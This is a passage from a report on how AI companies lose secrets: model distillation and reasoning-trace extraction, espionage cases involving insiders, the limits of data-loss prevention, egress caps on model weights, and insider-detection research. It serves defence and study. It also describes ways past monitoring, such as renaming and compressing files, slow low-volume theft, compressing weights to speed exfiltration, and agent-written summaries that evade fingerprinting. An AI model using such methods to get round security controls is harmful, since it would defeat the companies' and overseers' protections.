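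Identifying the copier can also help a defender decide which abilities to watch more closely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it traced each of the February campaigns to a particular company, using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, tips from industry partners. The three companies targeted different abilities. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, while MiniMax focused on coding and the use of software tools.

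OpenAI has made its hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. These tests measured whether an attacker could get the hidden reasoning. A copier can still learn from the model's answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, warn that some current defenses may give companies a false sense of security. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

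A company can disable its USB ports without disrupting its business, but it can't as easily block someone who copies its model by collecting the model's answers, because customers pay for those same answers. It can make this kind of copying slower and more expensive, but to prevent it completely, it would have to stop selling access to the model.

### When to stop spending

A company that looks for routes for theft will always find another, whether it is USB drives, printers, phones or windows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that even their list of 44 is incomplete. Critics can fairly complain that a plan with no particular adversary in mind gives a company no reason to stop looking. The study doesn't rank the measures within each level or estimate what the theft of a given insight would cost, so a company can't use it to decide which measures to skip.

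Supporters can answer that the levels provide a stopping point. A company picks the strength of attacker it wants to resist and builds the matching defenses. It doesn't need to know whether an OC3 attacker will be a criminal gang or one of its own engineers.

The value of the asset also limits how much is worth spending to protect it. Suppose a training recipe saves a company $200 million a year in computing costs, and its competitors will probably discover the same thing in six months. Keeping the recipe secret then preserves an advantage of roughly $100 million, and spending more than that on protection would lose the company money. This limit leaves out any harm to the public, which could be far larger if the recipe also made weapons research easier.

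The first answer works only up to a point. A company choosing between ISL3 and ISL4 has to judge the thief, because the choice depends on whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to want its methods. Some ISL4 rules also depend on the kind of thief. For example, a company can't list risky travel destinations without deciding which governments it is worried about. But it can make that judgment in advance, once for each asset, instead of guessing an employee's motives every time a file moves.

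## Whether self-motivated and state-directed insiders can be told apart

If a company can't tell who an employee is stealing for, it may as well ignore the question and focus on protecting its files. Whether it can tell depends on when the foreign government gets involved and how much of the government's contact with the employee the company can see. The best evidence comes from cases at aviation and social media companies, where investigators later reconstructed the contacts almost day by day.

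### How private ambition reaches a state

An employee who starts out acting alone can end up working for a government in several ways. The simplest is to offer their services. Noshir Gowadia was an engineer who had worked at Northrop on hiding the heat of the B-2 stealth bomber's engines. He left in 1986 and lived on consulting. By 2003 he had a new house on Maui with a mortgage of nearly $15,000 a month, and a contract with the Australian military had just fallen through. According to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department, he then flew to Chengdu, China, offered his expertise, and over two years helped engineers there design a cruise missile nozzle that would be hard to detect. The Chinese government paid him $110,000.

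Gowadia approached eight countries, which suggests that he wanted buyers and didn't much care which countries they were. But a go-between for the Chinese side had been in touch with him since January 2002, so it's hard to say who approached whom. He was also selling what he knew seventeen years after leaving Northrop, too late for a review of his downloads to have helped.

An intelligence service can also look for someone who has access and a reason to agree, such as debt, a stalled career or a wish for recognition. That person may never have thought of stealing anything before being approached. Money was a motive for 45 percent of the Americans in Herbig's study who started spying in the 1980s, but for only 28 percent of those who started after 1989. Divided loyalties came second in the later group, at 22 percent.

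A government talent program can attract an employee without anyone approaching them. It offers money or status to skilled people who bring their expertise home, and applicants write their own proposals. Most have nothing stolen to offer, but an applicant with a rival's designs can promise more, so the government can benefit from a theft it never requested. Ding applied for a talent plan in Shanghai months after he finished copying from Google's network, and he didn't need a handler to tell him what officials there would like to hear.

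The last route is a job or a contract. An engineer who joins a state-backed company may see it as an ordinary career move, and it often is one. The Saudi AI venture that Alfozan allegedly discussed with a member of the royal family could have been this kind of offer. Sometimes the state is the customer. Herbig describes Quan-sheng Shu, an American physicist with a small company in Virginia, who spent years arranging the sale of French rocket-fuel equipment for a Chinese launch site. Shu bribed Chinese officials to get the deal and earned about $387,000 in commission. Although he was plainly working for himself, the Chinese space program still got his technical advice.

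Under American law, an insider can commit economic espionage without taking orders from a government, so the offense can cover people who are neither purely self-motivated nor state-directed. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024) reports that Xiaoqing Zheng, who stole turbine secrets from General Electric (GE), argued that prosecutors hadn't proved that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. The appeals court ruled that they didn't have to prove this.

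### Who makes the first move

Herbig's study is the fourth in a series from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which has collected cases of American spies for decades. It covers 209 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2015, and how they started is known for 207 of them.

| Began spying | People | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends |
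|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 67 | 34 (51%) | 26 (39%) | 7 (10%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 (64%) | 15 (20%) | 12 (16%) |
| 1990–2015 | 66 | 39 (59%) | 16 (24%) | 11 (17%) |

Across the whole period, 58 percent volunteered and a foreign service recruited 28 percent. If AI companies' employees behave the same way, most of those who help a state will have volunteered. A company that watches only for foreign services recruiting its employees would be watching for the less common case.

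These figures probably understate the share of recruits. Herbig worked mostly from public sources, so the sample includes only spies who were caught or identified, and volunteers may be easier to catch. Thirteen of those who started after 1989 first approached a foreign embassy, and the FBI is widely known to watch embassy entrances. Others made their offers to undercover agents. A recruit whom a professional service found, trained and met abroad would be much less likely to appear in the table.

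The sample also differs from the staff of an AI company. It includes only American citizens, which would rule out Ding and Alfozan. Most of the 209 took government secrets, usually classified ones, for which the obvious buyer is a foreign government. An AI researcher can also sell to a competitor or start a company. "Volunteered" describes only the first contact, and someone who volunteered may be following a foreign government's detailed instructions within months.

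### Xu Yanjun's paid lectures

Xu Yanjun was an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and rose to deputy division director in a bureau responsible for science and technology. From 2013 to 2018, he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Xu* (2024), which upheld his conviction on appeal, describes how this worked.

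Xu mostly picked people with family or other ties to China. He paid for their travel and gave them a fee after the talk. Local specialists from state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing met him beforehand to go over the technology he wanted. They met the speaker during the visit, then judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Xu posed as "Qu Hui," an official of a provincial science association. His targets' employers included Boeing, Honeywell and the French engine maker Safran.

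In March 2017 a man claiming to run the Nanjing university's international exchange office wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, a GE Aviation employee. (This is not the Xiaoqing Zheng convicted over turbines.) David Zheng specialized in composite fan blades, which GE had spent heavily to develop. He agreed to give a talk in May, while visiting his family. He warned his hosts that he couldn't share GE's confidential information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip, he downloaded five export-controlled training files without permission and saved them to his own computer.

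In China his contact introduced him to "Qu Hui." After the talk Zheng received $3,500, and "Qu Hui" invited him to come back whenever he liked. The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed Zheng in November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. At the FBI's direction, he told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe and that he couldn't come to China that spring. Xu offered to meet him in Europe and asked him to bring his work laptop and copy its files to a portable drive. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes, and investigators found photographs of Zheng's family and a handwritten list of detailed questions about the fan blades.

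The state was involved from the first message, before Zheng had taken anything. GE couldn't have seen that, because the invitation came through a social network in the name of a real university, and paid lectures are a normal part of an expert's career. GE could have seen the download. But Zheng had not yet met Xu that day, and a security team would have found what it would find in a case like Li's at xAI, an engineer putting company files on a personal computer. The download would have looked much worse if GE had also known about the trip to China a short time later. But many engineers visit their families, and Zheng would have had to report the talk for GE to connect it with the files.

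James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified that Xu had followed the "recruitment cycle," the step-by-step process that all intelligence services use. Each step was small, starting with a talk that Zheng had promised would contain nothing secret, but within a year Xu was asking for Zheng's laptop.

### The Twitter employees

A Saudi official allegedly cultivated two Twitter employees within a year. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors charged him, so the claims about him remain allegations.

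Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Binasaker began by asking for help verifying the prince's account, the kind of request Abouammo's job required him to handle. In December they met in London, where Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch and raised the subject of @mujtahidd, an anonymous critic of the royal family. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000.

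Abouammo began looking up the critic's private details within a week, according to *Criminal Complaint*, a 2019 affidavit by the FBI agent Letitia Wu. He used an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a new bank account in Lebanon in the name of Abouammo's father. Two more payments of $100,000 followed after Abouammo left Twitter.

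Nobody recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on what he had looked up, though there was a lot of circumstantial evidence. The jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out one conviction, for faking an invoice, because prosecutors had charged him in California although he made the invoice at home in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling didn't affect the foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to Internazionale's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026).

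Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter running. Wu says an intermediary, who ran a Saudi marketing company, phoned him in February 2015, a year and a half after he joined Twitter. They had dinner, and the intermediary posted a photograph of them together, calling Alzabarah the only Saudi at Twitter. In May, Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours. He told his wife he was going at the request of a royal family member's office.

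Within a week of his return he allegedly started opening users' private data in bulk. By November he had looked at more than 6,000 accounts, including about 5,700 in June, or roughly 190 a day. Wu found a note in which he seemed to ask Binasaker whether a Saudi reward for information on terrorism "applies to us." If she read the note correctly, he was seeking personal gain while working for a foreign government.

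In both cases the state got involved first and the lookups followed within days. Twitter could see some of the contact, because Binasaker sent requests and at least one document about a critic to Abouammo's work email. But dealing with influential Saudis was Abouammo's job, so the messages would have been easy to explain. Twitter couldn't see the Lebanese bank account. It required staff to report gifts worth more than $100, but it relied on the employee to report the watch.

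The clearest evidence was in Twitter's own records. Neither man's job required him to open users' private data, and the system logged each time he did. Without knowing anything about Saudi politics, a reviewer could have asked why an engineer responsible for keeping the site up was reading thousands of profiles. Twitter could have stopped both men by limiting the tool to people who needed it, but according to Wu, it did so only after December 2015.

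Twitter questioned Alzabarah about the lookups late that year, after someone warned the company that Saudi operatives were grooming him. He and his family fled to Saudi Arabia, where he got a job at the crown prince's foundation.

### Recruiters on job sites

Xu's colleague used LinkedIn in 2017, and official warnings from 2026 suggest that the method has since become routine. On 3 June 2026, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint bulletin about China's military intelligence services. The American edition, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the approach step by step.

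The recruiters advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, in the name of a consultancy that claims to be outside China. They rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They interview people by video, if at all, and then ask for a trial report on a harmless subject, such as trade. After that, the "client" asks for more privileged material and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. The recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of someone the applicant has never met.

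The targets include current and former officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used* (2026). NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* notes that New Zealand issued a similar warning in 2024. Beijing has repeatedly rejected such claims as "pure fabrication," according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

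A week after the bulletin, the Justice Department announced that it had seized the web addresses of thirteen fake consulting firms, which the FBI attributed to suspected Chinese agents. The operators had used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, pressed applicants for "insider" information, and denied that any foreign government was involved.

The agencies wrote for people with access to government secrets, and neither the bulletin nor the announcement mentions AI companies, but the method would be easy to use on their engineers. Engineers already take paid consulting work, and one of the job sites in the Justice Department's case, Wellfound, specializes in startups. A recruiter could ask for a general report on how companies train large models, then for a better-paid one on how a particular company does it. The engineer could write both from memory, at home on a personal laptop,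 where the employer wouldn't see the work.

An engineer might not know that they are working for a state. If an intelligence service posed as a consultancy in Singapore and hired them for side work, they would honestly tell an investigator that they were doing it for themselves.

### What changes when there is a handler

All this seems to support people who consider the distinction useless, and it probably is useless for sorting suspects on the day a file moves. Employees move from one category to the other, some never learn which they are in, and log entries look the same for both.

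The distinction is more useful for planning, because a handler can change how an employee steals. Xu brought data storage, cash and a plan to meet where other GE staff wouldn't see them. He also brought a list of questions, so Zheng wouldn't have had to guess which files mattered. An intelligence service can also supply a safer way to communicate, advise on what the employer monitors, and use one recruit to find others. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with arranging a "dead drop" (cash left in a hidden place for someone else to collect) and with helping Chinese intelligence recruit members of the US military.

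Above all, a handler usually wants the employee to stay. Abouammo told the FBI that his decision to leave Twitter made Binasaker unhappy, and that pressure from his Saudi contacts was one of his reasons for going. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, about half spied for at least a year and 18 percent for five years or more. A lone thief with a job offer has no handler to keep him in place. Li, for example, allegedly copied xAI's files and resigned three days later.

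These are only tendencies, and the known cases include exceptions to each of them.

| | Thief acting alone | Employee with a handler | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they take | Whatever looks useful | Answers to specific questions | Alzabarah allegedly opened thousands of accounts |
| Pace | Bulk copying in a few days | Small amounts over a long time | Ding copied for eleven months |
| Communication | None needed until there is a buyer | Encrypted apps, meetings abroad | Binasaker emailed Abouammo at work |
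| Departure | Soon after copying | As late as possible | Abouammo left after about five months |

The two Twitter employees are the best example of why not to infer too much from an insider's behavior. They used the same tool and allegedly served the same official. Yet Wu lists only seven days on which Abouammo opened the critic's account. Alzabarah accessed about 190 accounts a day, so an alarm set for unusual volume would have caught only him.

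Departure monitoring loses the most effectiveness once a state has recruited the insider, because agents tend to stay and those who leave may already have stopped stealing. When Abouammo resigned on 22 May 2015, a review of the previous ninety days would have gone back to 21 February and found only the last of his seven days of lookups.

Checks at hiring are also less effective against state recruitment, because the approach may come later. According to Wu, Alzabarah had been at Twitter for eighteen months before the intermediary called. Requiring two people to approve a transfer works well against someone with no accomplice, but a service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit the second. Abouammo told the FBI he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials. Software that monitors uploads does little to stop an employee who carries a work laptop to a coffee shop in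 Belgium. Employees also have less fear of losing their careers if a foreign government has promised them a home and a job.

Limits on access and egress remain mostly effective, but they would have done little to stop Zheng, who took five files on a subject he worked on every day.

The distinction matters again once a company finds something suspicious. A company naturally wants to question an ordinary thief quickly and get the files back, as xAI tried to do with Li. But after Twitter questioned Alzabarah, he left the country. When the FBI approached Zheng, he helped it catch the officer who had been recruiting engineers for years. A company that sees any sign of a foreign government's involvement therefore has good reason to contact the FBI before questioning the employee.

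## Whether data-loss prevention stops employees from taking code and model files

Data-loss prevention software is good at preventing careless copying but much less reliable against someone who sets out to take code or ideas. David Zheng saved five restricted GE files to his own computer before GE knew about his invitation to China, and the software is meant to catch that kind of copying, whoever it is for. xAI had such software, and it recorded Xuechen Li's alleged upload without stopping it. A limit on outgoing data can, however, make stealing model weights extremely slow.

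### Recognizing a sensitive file

The company first has to mark the files it wants to protect. The simplest way is for a file's author to choose a label, such as "confidential," that stays with the file. People forget to label files, so many products also do it automatically. Microsoft's *Protecting your organization’s Source Code and Product Development Files* describes classifiers that look for anything resembling source code or product plans. These classifiers are models trained on large numbers of sample files. An administrator can first run them in simulation to see what they would label.

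A label protects a file only while it stays attached. When someone pastes text into a new document, as Ding did at Google, the label usually doesn't carry over.

The software can also examine the content itself. Pattern matching searches for text with a known form, such as a credit card number or the words "internal only." It detects standard identifiers well but is poor at judging what text means. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on data-loss prevention for AI coding agents, points out that these tools can't distinguish a working key to a cloud account from an example key in a manual. A secret training method has no standard form, so nobody can write a pattern for it unless the document includes a codename.

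Fingerprinting compares outgoing files with known originals. In Microsoft's version, an administrator uploads a document and the software reduces its pattern of words to a short code, called a hash. The software stores only the hash and checks later files against it. An exact match fails after any change to the text, and Microsoft warns that even converting a file to a newer format can prevent a full match. The administrator can accept partial matches, with a threshold between 30 and 90 percent of the text. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but causes more false alarms.

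Microsoft built this feature for forms and templates, and its limits reflect that. A company can store about 100 fingerprints, and the software can't check password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files larger than 4 megabytes. That might be enough for a lab's most important design documents, but it is far too little for a code base with thousands of files that change every day.

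### Watching laptops and web traffic

Most companies install a monitoring program on each laptop. When someone tries to move a sensitive file, the program records the action, warns the person or blocks the transfer. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists the actions that Microsoft's program covers, including uploads, copying to the clipboard, USB drives, network folders, printing and Bluetooth. When someone copies a file to a USB drive, the program records the user, the time, the file's name and the drive's serial number, which could help an investigator find the drive. On Windows, existing rules still apply when the laptop is offline, but the company doesn't see the records until the laptop reconnects.

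A buyer could easily overlook gaps in what the program monitors. According to an edition of the guide that covers Windows releases up to 22H2, it can't monitor pasting into a browser on a Mac, and it can monitor source code in C, C++ and Java but not Python, the language of most AI research. Microsoft may have fixed both gaps since then, but an AI company should still test the program on its own files before relying on it.

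Web inspection uses a gateway at the edge of the company's network to decrypt outgoing traffic, check it against the company's rules, encrypt it again and send it on. Approved cloud services can also record who shared which file with an outsider. But the gateway can't inspect the contents of a file encrypted before it was sent, or any traffic that takes another route, such as a phone's mobile connection.

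### Why source code is hard to police

Engineers copy code throughout the day. They download it to their laptops, move it to test machines, paste it into chats to ask about an error, and sometimes publish it. A company couldn't block all of this without stopping its engineers from working, and recording it instead would generate far more alerts than anyone could read.

The part of a training pipeline that a competitor would most want may be only a dozen lines long, and data-loss prevention tools differ in how small a piece of code they look for. Microsoft says its source-code classifier can recognize as few as 20 lines embedded in another document. Cloudflare inspects web traffic for other companies, and its *Source code detection improvements* (2026) reports that scanning for partial code raised too many false alarms. Since July 2026, Cloudflare's tool has flagged only whole source files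 of at least 500 characters and ignored code inside chat messages and Word documents. Most code sent in those formats is harmless, but a thief could use them to send a dozen stolen lines.

Changing a file's format can also defeat matching. xAI says Li renamed and compressed his files before uploading them. Good software can look inside common compressed formats, but it has much more trouble with code that someone has rewritten in another programming language or summarized in plain English. These versions still contain the method, which is the valuable part, even if none of the original text remains.

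Splitting repositories makes the job easier, because the company can apply strict rules to a few closed projects and looser ones to everything else.

### Egress limits and the size of weights

Weights are easier to protect than code because a company has few weight files, the files are very large, and they have few legitimate destinations, nearly all of them the company's own servers. The company can forbid copying the files anywhere else and cap outgoing data in case someone gets around the rule.

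A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. If outbound traffic is limited to 1 megabit per second, sending out the weights would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, while sending out a 1-megabyte design document would take eight seconds.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A few paragraphs describing a method | 1 kilobyte | Less than a hundredth of a second |
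| A design document | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds |
| A training pipeline of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| Trillion-parameter weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
| The same weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 185 days |

A cap works without recognizing the file, so renaming or encrypting the weights doesn't get them out any sooner. Compressing them does speed up the theft, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. Storing each parameter in half a byte loses some quality but cuts the transfer to 46 days. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want. The cap should also apply to all servers combined. If a hundred servers could each send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controlled them all could remove the full weights in under two days.

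Outgoing data is hardest to cap on the machines that answer customers. A token is about four bytes of text, so a service that sends out 500 billion tokens a day sends about 2 terabytes, as much as the weights. A cap high enough to allow that traffic would also allow someone to send out a stolen model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed hardware cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company needs other controls if it isn't. They suggest reducing the outputs, for example by removing the model's reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

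Machines with narrower jobs can have much tighter limits on what they send out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks a random sample of a model's answers for signs that someone is smuggling out weights inside them. That server has to report little more than whether each answer passed, so a company could block almost everything else.

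Anthropic has said more than most companies about using such a cap. In May 2025 it called its egress controls "preliminary" and did not disclose the limit. It said that unusual bandwidth use could reveal an attempted theft, which its security systems could then block, and that it expected to lower the limits over time. It also said that building the controls had required it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect other problems. It said the first version of its new safeguards as a whole would "almost certainly not be perfect." *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* rates such limits more highly, ranking strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses.

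A cap on network traffic mainly delays the theft, and someone has to use that time to look for the thief. If nobody investigates for 185 days, the thief will have the whole model. The cap also doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights to a portable drive, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The company still needs locked rooms and a second person to approve any copying of weights.

### Google's test with fifteen employees

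Some tools ignore the content of files and look for unusual behavior. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, a system that Google has used since 2018.

Google's Facade system scores each visit an employee makes to a document, database table or internal website. One neural network summarizes the employee by their colleagues, including the people they meet, the people whose code they review and those who share their manager. Another summarizes the document by who has opened it before. If the two summaries are far apart, the score is high. Google trains the system with real log entries as examples of normal behavior and creates abnormal examples by pairing one employee's action with another employee's profile, so it doesn't need examples of past thefts.

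To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of their four targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues then checked whether Facade could pick out these employees from more than 100,000 others. If analysts investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would find three or four of the fifteen. This assumes that analysts always recognize a thief when they look at that person's activity.

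Missing eleven or twelve out of fifteen is still better than the alternatives. At a company that logs 10 million events a day, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 alerts a day, more than any ordinary security team could read. Earlier studies reviewed in *AnyThreat* (2018) had rates between 0.18 and 4.73 percent, on data not designed for studying insiders. Facade's rate is below 0.01 percent, but checking individual events would still have required thousands of reviews a day at Google, so Kantchelian and colleagues ranked people instead.

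The test made detection easier than it should have been, because the volunteers were looking outside their own areas. Facade can't detect someone who misuses files that their job requires. An engineer like Li, who worked across most of xAI's technology, would have had little reason to open anything that looked out of place. The volunteers also weren't allowed to remove any data, which made detection harder than it should have been, because software that watches for copying couldn't catch them.

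### The CERT dataset and other tests

Few academic researchers can test their methods inside a company like Google, so many use the CERT dataset, a collection of computer logs from imaginary employees. Glasser and Lindauer built it for a US military research program and describe the process in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). They gave each employee a job, friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, then added a few thieves and saboteurs. In one scenario, an employee whose group has had layoffs becomes unhappy, starts keeping irregular hours and uploads documents to Dropbox.

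The dataset has several versions. One covers 2,000 employees over 18 months, according to *Audit-LLM* (2024). Another has five insiders among 3,995 ordinary users, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), a review of the field.

Systems tested on this data can catch most threats, but they also raise many false alarms. *ADSAGE* (2020) compared earlier studies and found that the best of those that reported a detection rate caught 86 percent of threats, with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, which would mean 200,000 false alarms on a million samples. Another study scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But it used a small part of the data, and its software used information about whether each employee later quit, which a real company can't know in advance.

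Better scores might not carry over to real companies either, because Glasser and Lindauer invented both the innocent and the guilty behavior. They wrote that the data can at best confirm that a system detects threats that fit their own models of how people act. For example, researchers can use it to test whether software finds the people who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves. Kantchelian and colleagues add that innocent behavior is much more varied in a real company, so tests on CERT data probably understate false alarms. The dataset also resembles an ordinary office of the early 2010s. Its main logs cover logins, email, files, websites and devices, but much of an AI company's work happens in shared code repositories and chats with AI assistants.

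Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) came closer to real conditions in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, using 16 months of monitoring data from 5,500 real computer users, who each generated about 1,000 events per working day. A separate team secretly added 54 simulated incidents of 28 kinds. Combining the scores of many detectors worked almost as well as using the best single detector, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. But they couldn't calculate a true false-alarm rate, because nobody knew whether some of the real users were also doing something wrong, and a company that tests software on its own staff has the same problem.

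A newer simulation, *OrgForge-IT* (2026), illustrates why a single suspicious event is weak evidence of a threat. It produced 2,904 records over 51 simulated days, of which 106, or about one in 27, came from threats. Detectors that waited for several related signs did better than those that reacted to single events, which raised too many false alarms. An AI company could likewise treat a large download as routine unless the engineer had also just connected a personal storage account. However, the file may already have left the company by the time a second sign appears.

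### Ways out that the tools miss

Data-loss prevention software has nothing to record when an employee photographs a screen with a personal phone, memorizes a method, or hides a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors say Alfozan did, because no file moves. The ban on cameras and microphones that Thiergart and colleagues propose would help in the most secure rooms, but most AI researchers work in ordinary offices with phones on their desks, and a ban can't stop them from memorizing what they see.

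Approved cloud services are a more ordinary gap. A company that stores its files with a cloud provider can't block that provider's web address, which employees' personal accounts may also use. Some products can tell company accounts from personal ones, but only if the company has set them up to do so. The problem was especially awkward for Google because Ding's personal account was on Google's own cloud.

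### AI assistants and whole code bases

Engineers now routinely send code to AI tools to have it explained or fixed. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that when the tool belongs to another company, code sent for ordinary work and code being deliberately stolen go through the same interface and over the same route. Blocking the tool would stop both, but it would make the engineers' work considerably harder.

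*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that checks each AI request before it leaves the company, using fixed patterns and an in-house model that considers the surrounding text. Depending on the rules for that use, the gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the answer. According to the paper, this reduces leaks but doesn't guarantee that it will catch everything. This approach would also work less well for AI research, because a fake card number can stand in for a real one, but an engineer can't get help with a secret training method by asking about a different method.

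AI companies can avoid some of this by using their own models internally, which keeps the code inside the company but makes unusual behavior harder to spot. An AI agent looking for the cause of a bug may open thousands of files in a few minutes under an engineer's name, so a count of opened files is now weak evidence of what the engineer is doing. Facade doesn't cover AI agents because it assesses people using information about their colleagues, and agents have no colleagues.

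An agent can also search a whole code base and give the engineer a one-page explanation of how it works. A size limit or a fingerprint is unlikely to catch the page, because it is so short and may share no lines with the original code. The company's best evidence may be the agent's log of what the engineer asked for, because a request to explain every team's training methods is easier to question than a list of 3,000 opened files.

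AI may also help defenders. *PolicyGuard* proposes software that a company can configure with written descriptions of its secrets, whereas existing AI safety filters generally need retraining to recognize a new category such as "unreleased product roadmaps." The proposed software could still misclassify a company's secrets.

### Against a trained, patient agent

An employee leaving for a new job with a few days to collect files will probably copy in bulk, which data-loss prevention tools detect best. A recruited insider can take very little at a time and only from files the job requires, while the foreign intelligence service buys the same security products and studies their limits. Dean estimates that a company's most important secrets amount to a kilobyte a month, and any cap on outgoing data that still let people work would allow that much.

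Existing tests provide little evidence about slow theft. Goldberg and colleagues limited each simulated incident to a month, noting that two-thirds of known insider cases develop faster than that. Kantchelian and colleagues tested whether the software may learn to treat a slow theft as normal by adding simulated attacks to Facade's training data as if they were innocent. Facade could still find some of them when the data contained four copies of each, but with 256 or more it did worse than chance. A real spy would struggle to repeat an action that often without anyone noticing, and the first visit to an unfamiliar document would still get a high score.

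Taking data slowly helps a spy much less with weights. A spy who used only 1 percent of a 1-megabit-per-second cap, to avoid standing out, would need about fifty years to remove the 2-terabyte model. An intelligence service that wants the weights therefore has to get around the cap. It could tamper with the equipment that enforces the cap, recruit an administrator who can raise it, or have someone carry a drive out of the building.

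## Whether warning signs identify a future thief

Data-loss prevention software can't detect a theft until someone tries to move a file. Companies would like to spot a thief sooner, from signs such as a grudge, money trouble or a sudden interest in another team's work. Researchers have collected such signs from known cases for decades. Many thieves and spies did show them, but so do a great many employees who never steal anything.

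### The entitled independent and the ambitious leader

The best-known account of employees who steal trade secrets comes from CERT, a security research program at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues studied 48 American cases that had reached the courts and had enough public detail to analyze. They sorted the cases into two types.

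The entitled independent (27 cases) acts mostly alone and takes files to a new job or a side business. This person has often worked on the stolen material and feels it partly belongs to them. About half stole files within a month of resigning. A third had shown dissatisfaction, typically because the employer had refused them something, such as a raise or promotion. Few tried to hide what they were doing. More than a third had no particular plan for the files and took them just in case.

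The ambitious leader (21 cases) has a larger purpose, such as launching a competing product, and recruits others to help. In about half of these cases, the main insider had access to only part of what they wanted and had to get more. One woman passed documents to a company abroad for almost two years. Weeks before leaving the country with a company laptop, she asked her supervisor for a project that would let her see more sensitive material.

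| | Entitled independent | Ambitious leader | All 48 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Actively deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | 31% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |

Some people appear in both of the last two rows because they started early and were still copying at the end. By the time of the theft, 65 percent of the thieves had accepted another job or started a competing company. Xuechen Li, who allegedly uploaded data from xAI three days before he resigned, with a job waiting at OpenAI, is close to the typical case. Linwei Ding, who copied for eleven months and founded a company in China, is more like the ambitious leaders, though he seems to have copied alone.

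Twelve of the 48 thefts were meant to benefit a foreign government or company. Moore and colleagues counted all twelve as ambitious-leader cases, reasoning that loyalty to another country works like recruitment by a leader. These cases make up more than half of that group and may account for some of its longer planning. Moore and colleagues don't give separate timing figures for them, so the study doesn't show how early a thief with a foreign backer usually starts.

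CERT's researchers found that nearly every sabotage case followed one distinct pattern, but they couldn't find a single pattern for theft, according to an excerpt from their later book published by InformIT.

### The critical path

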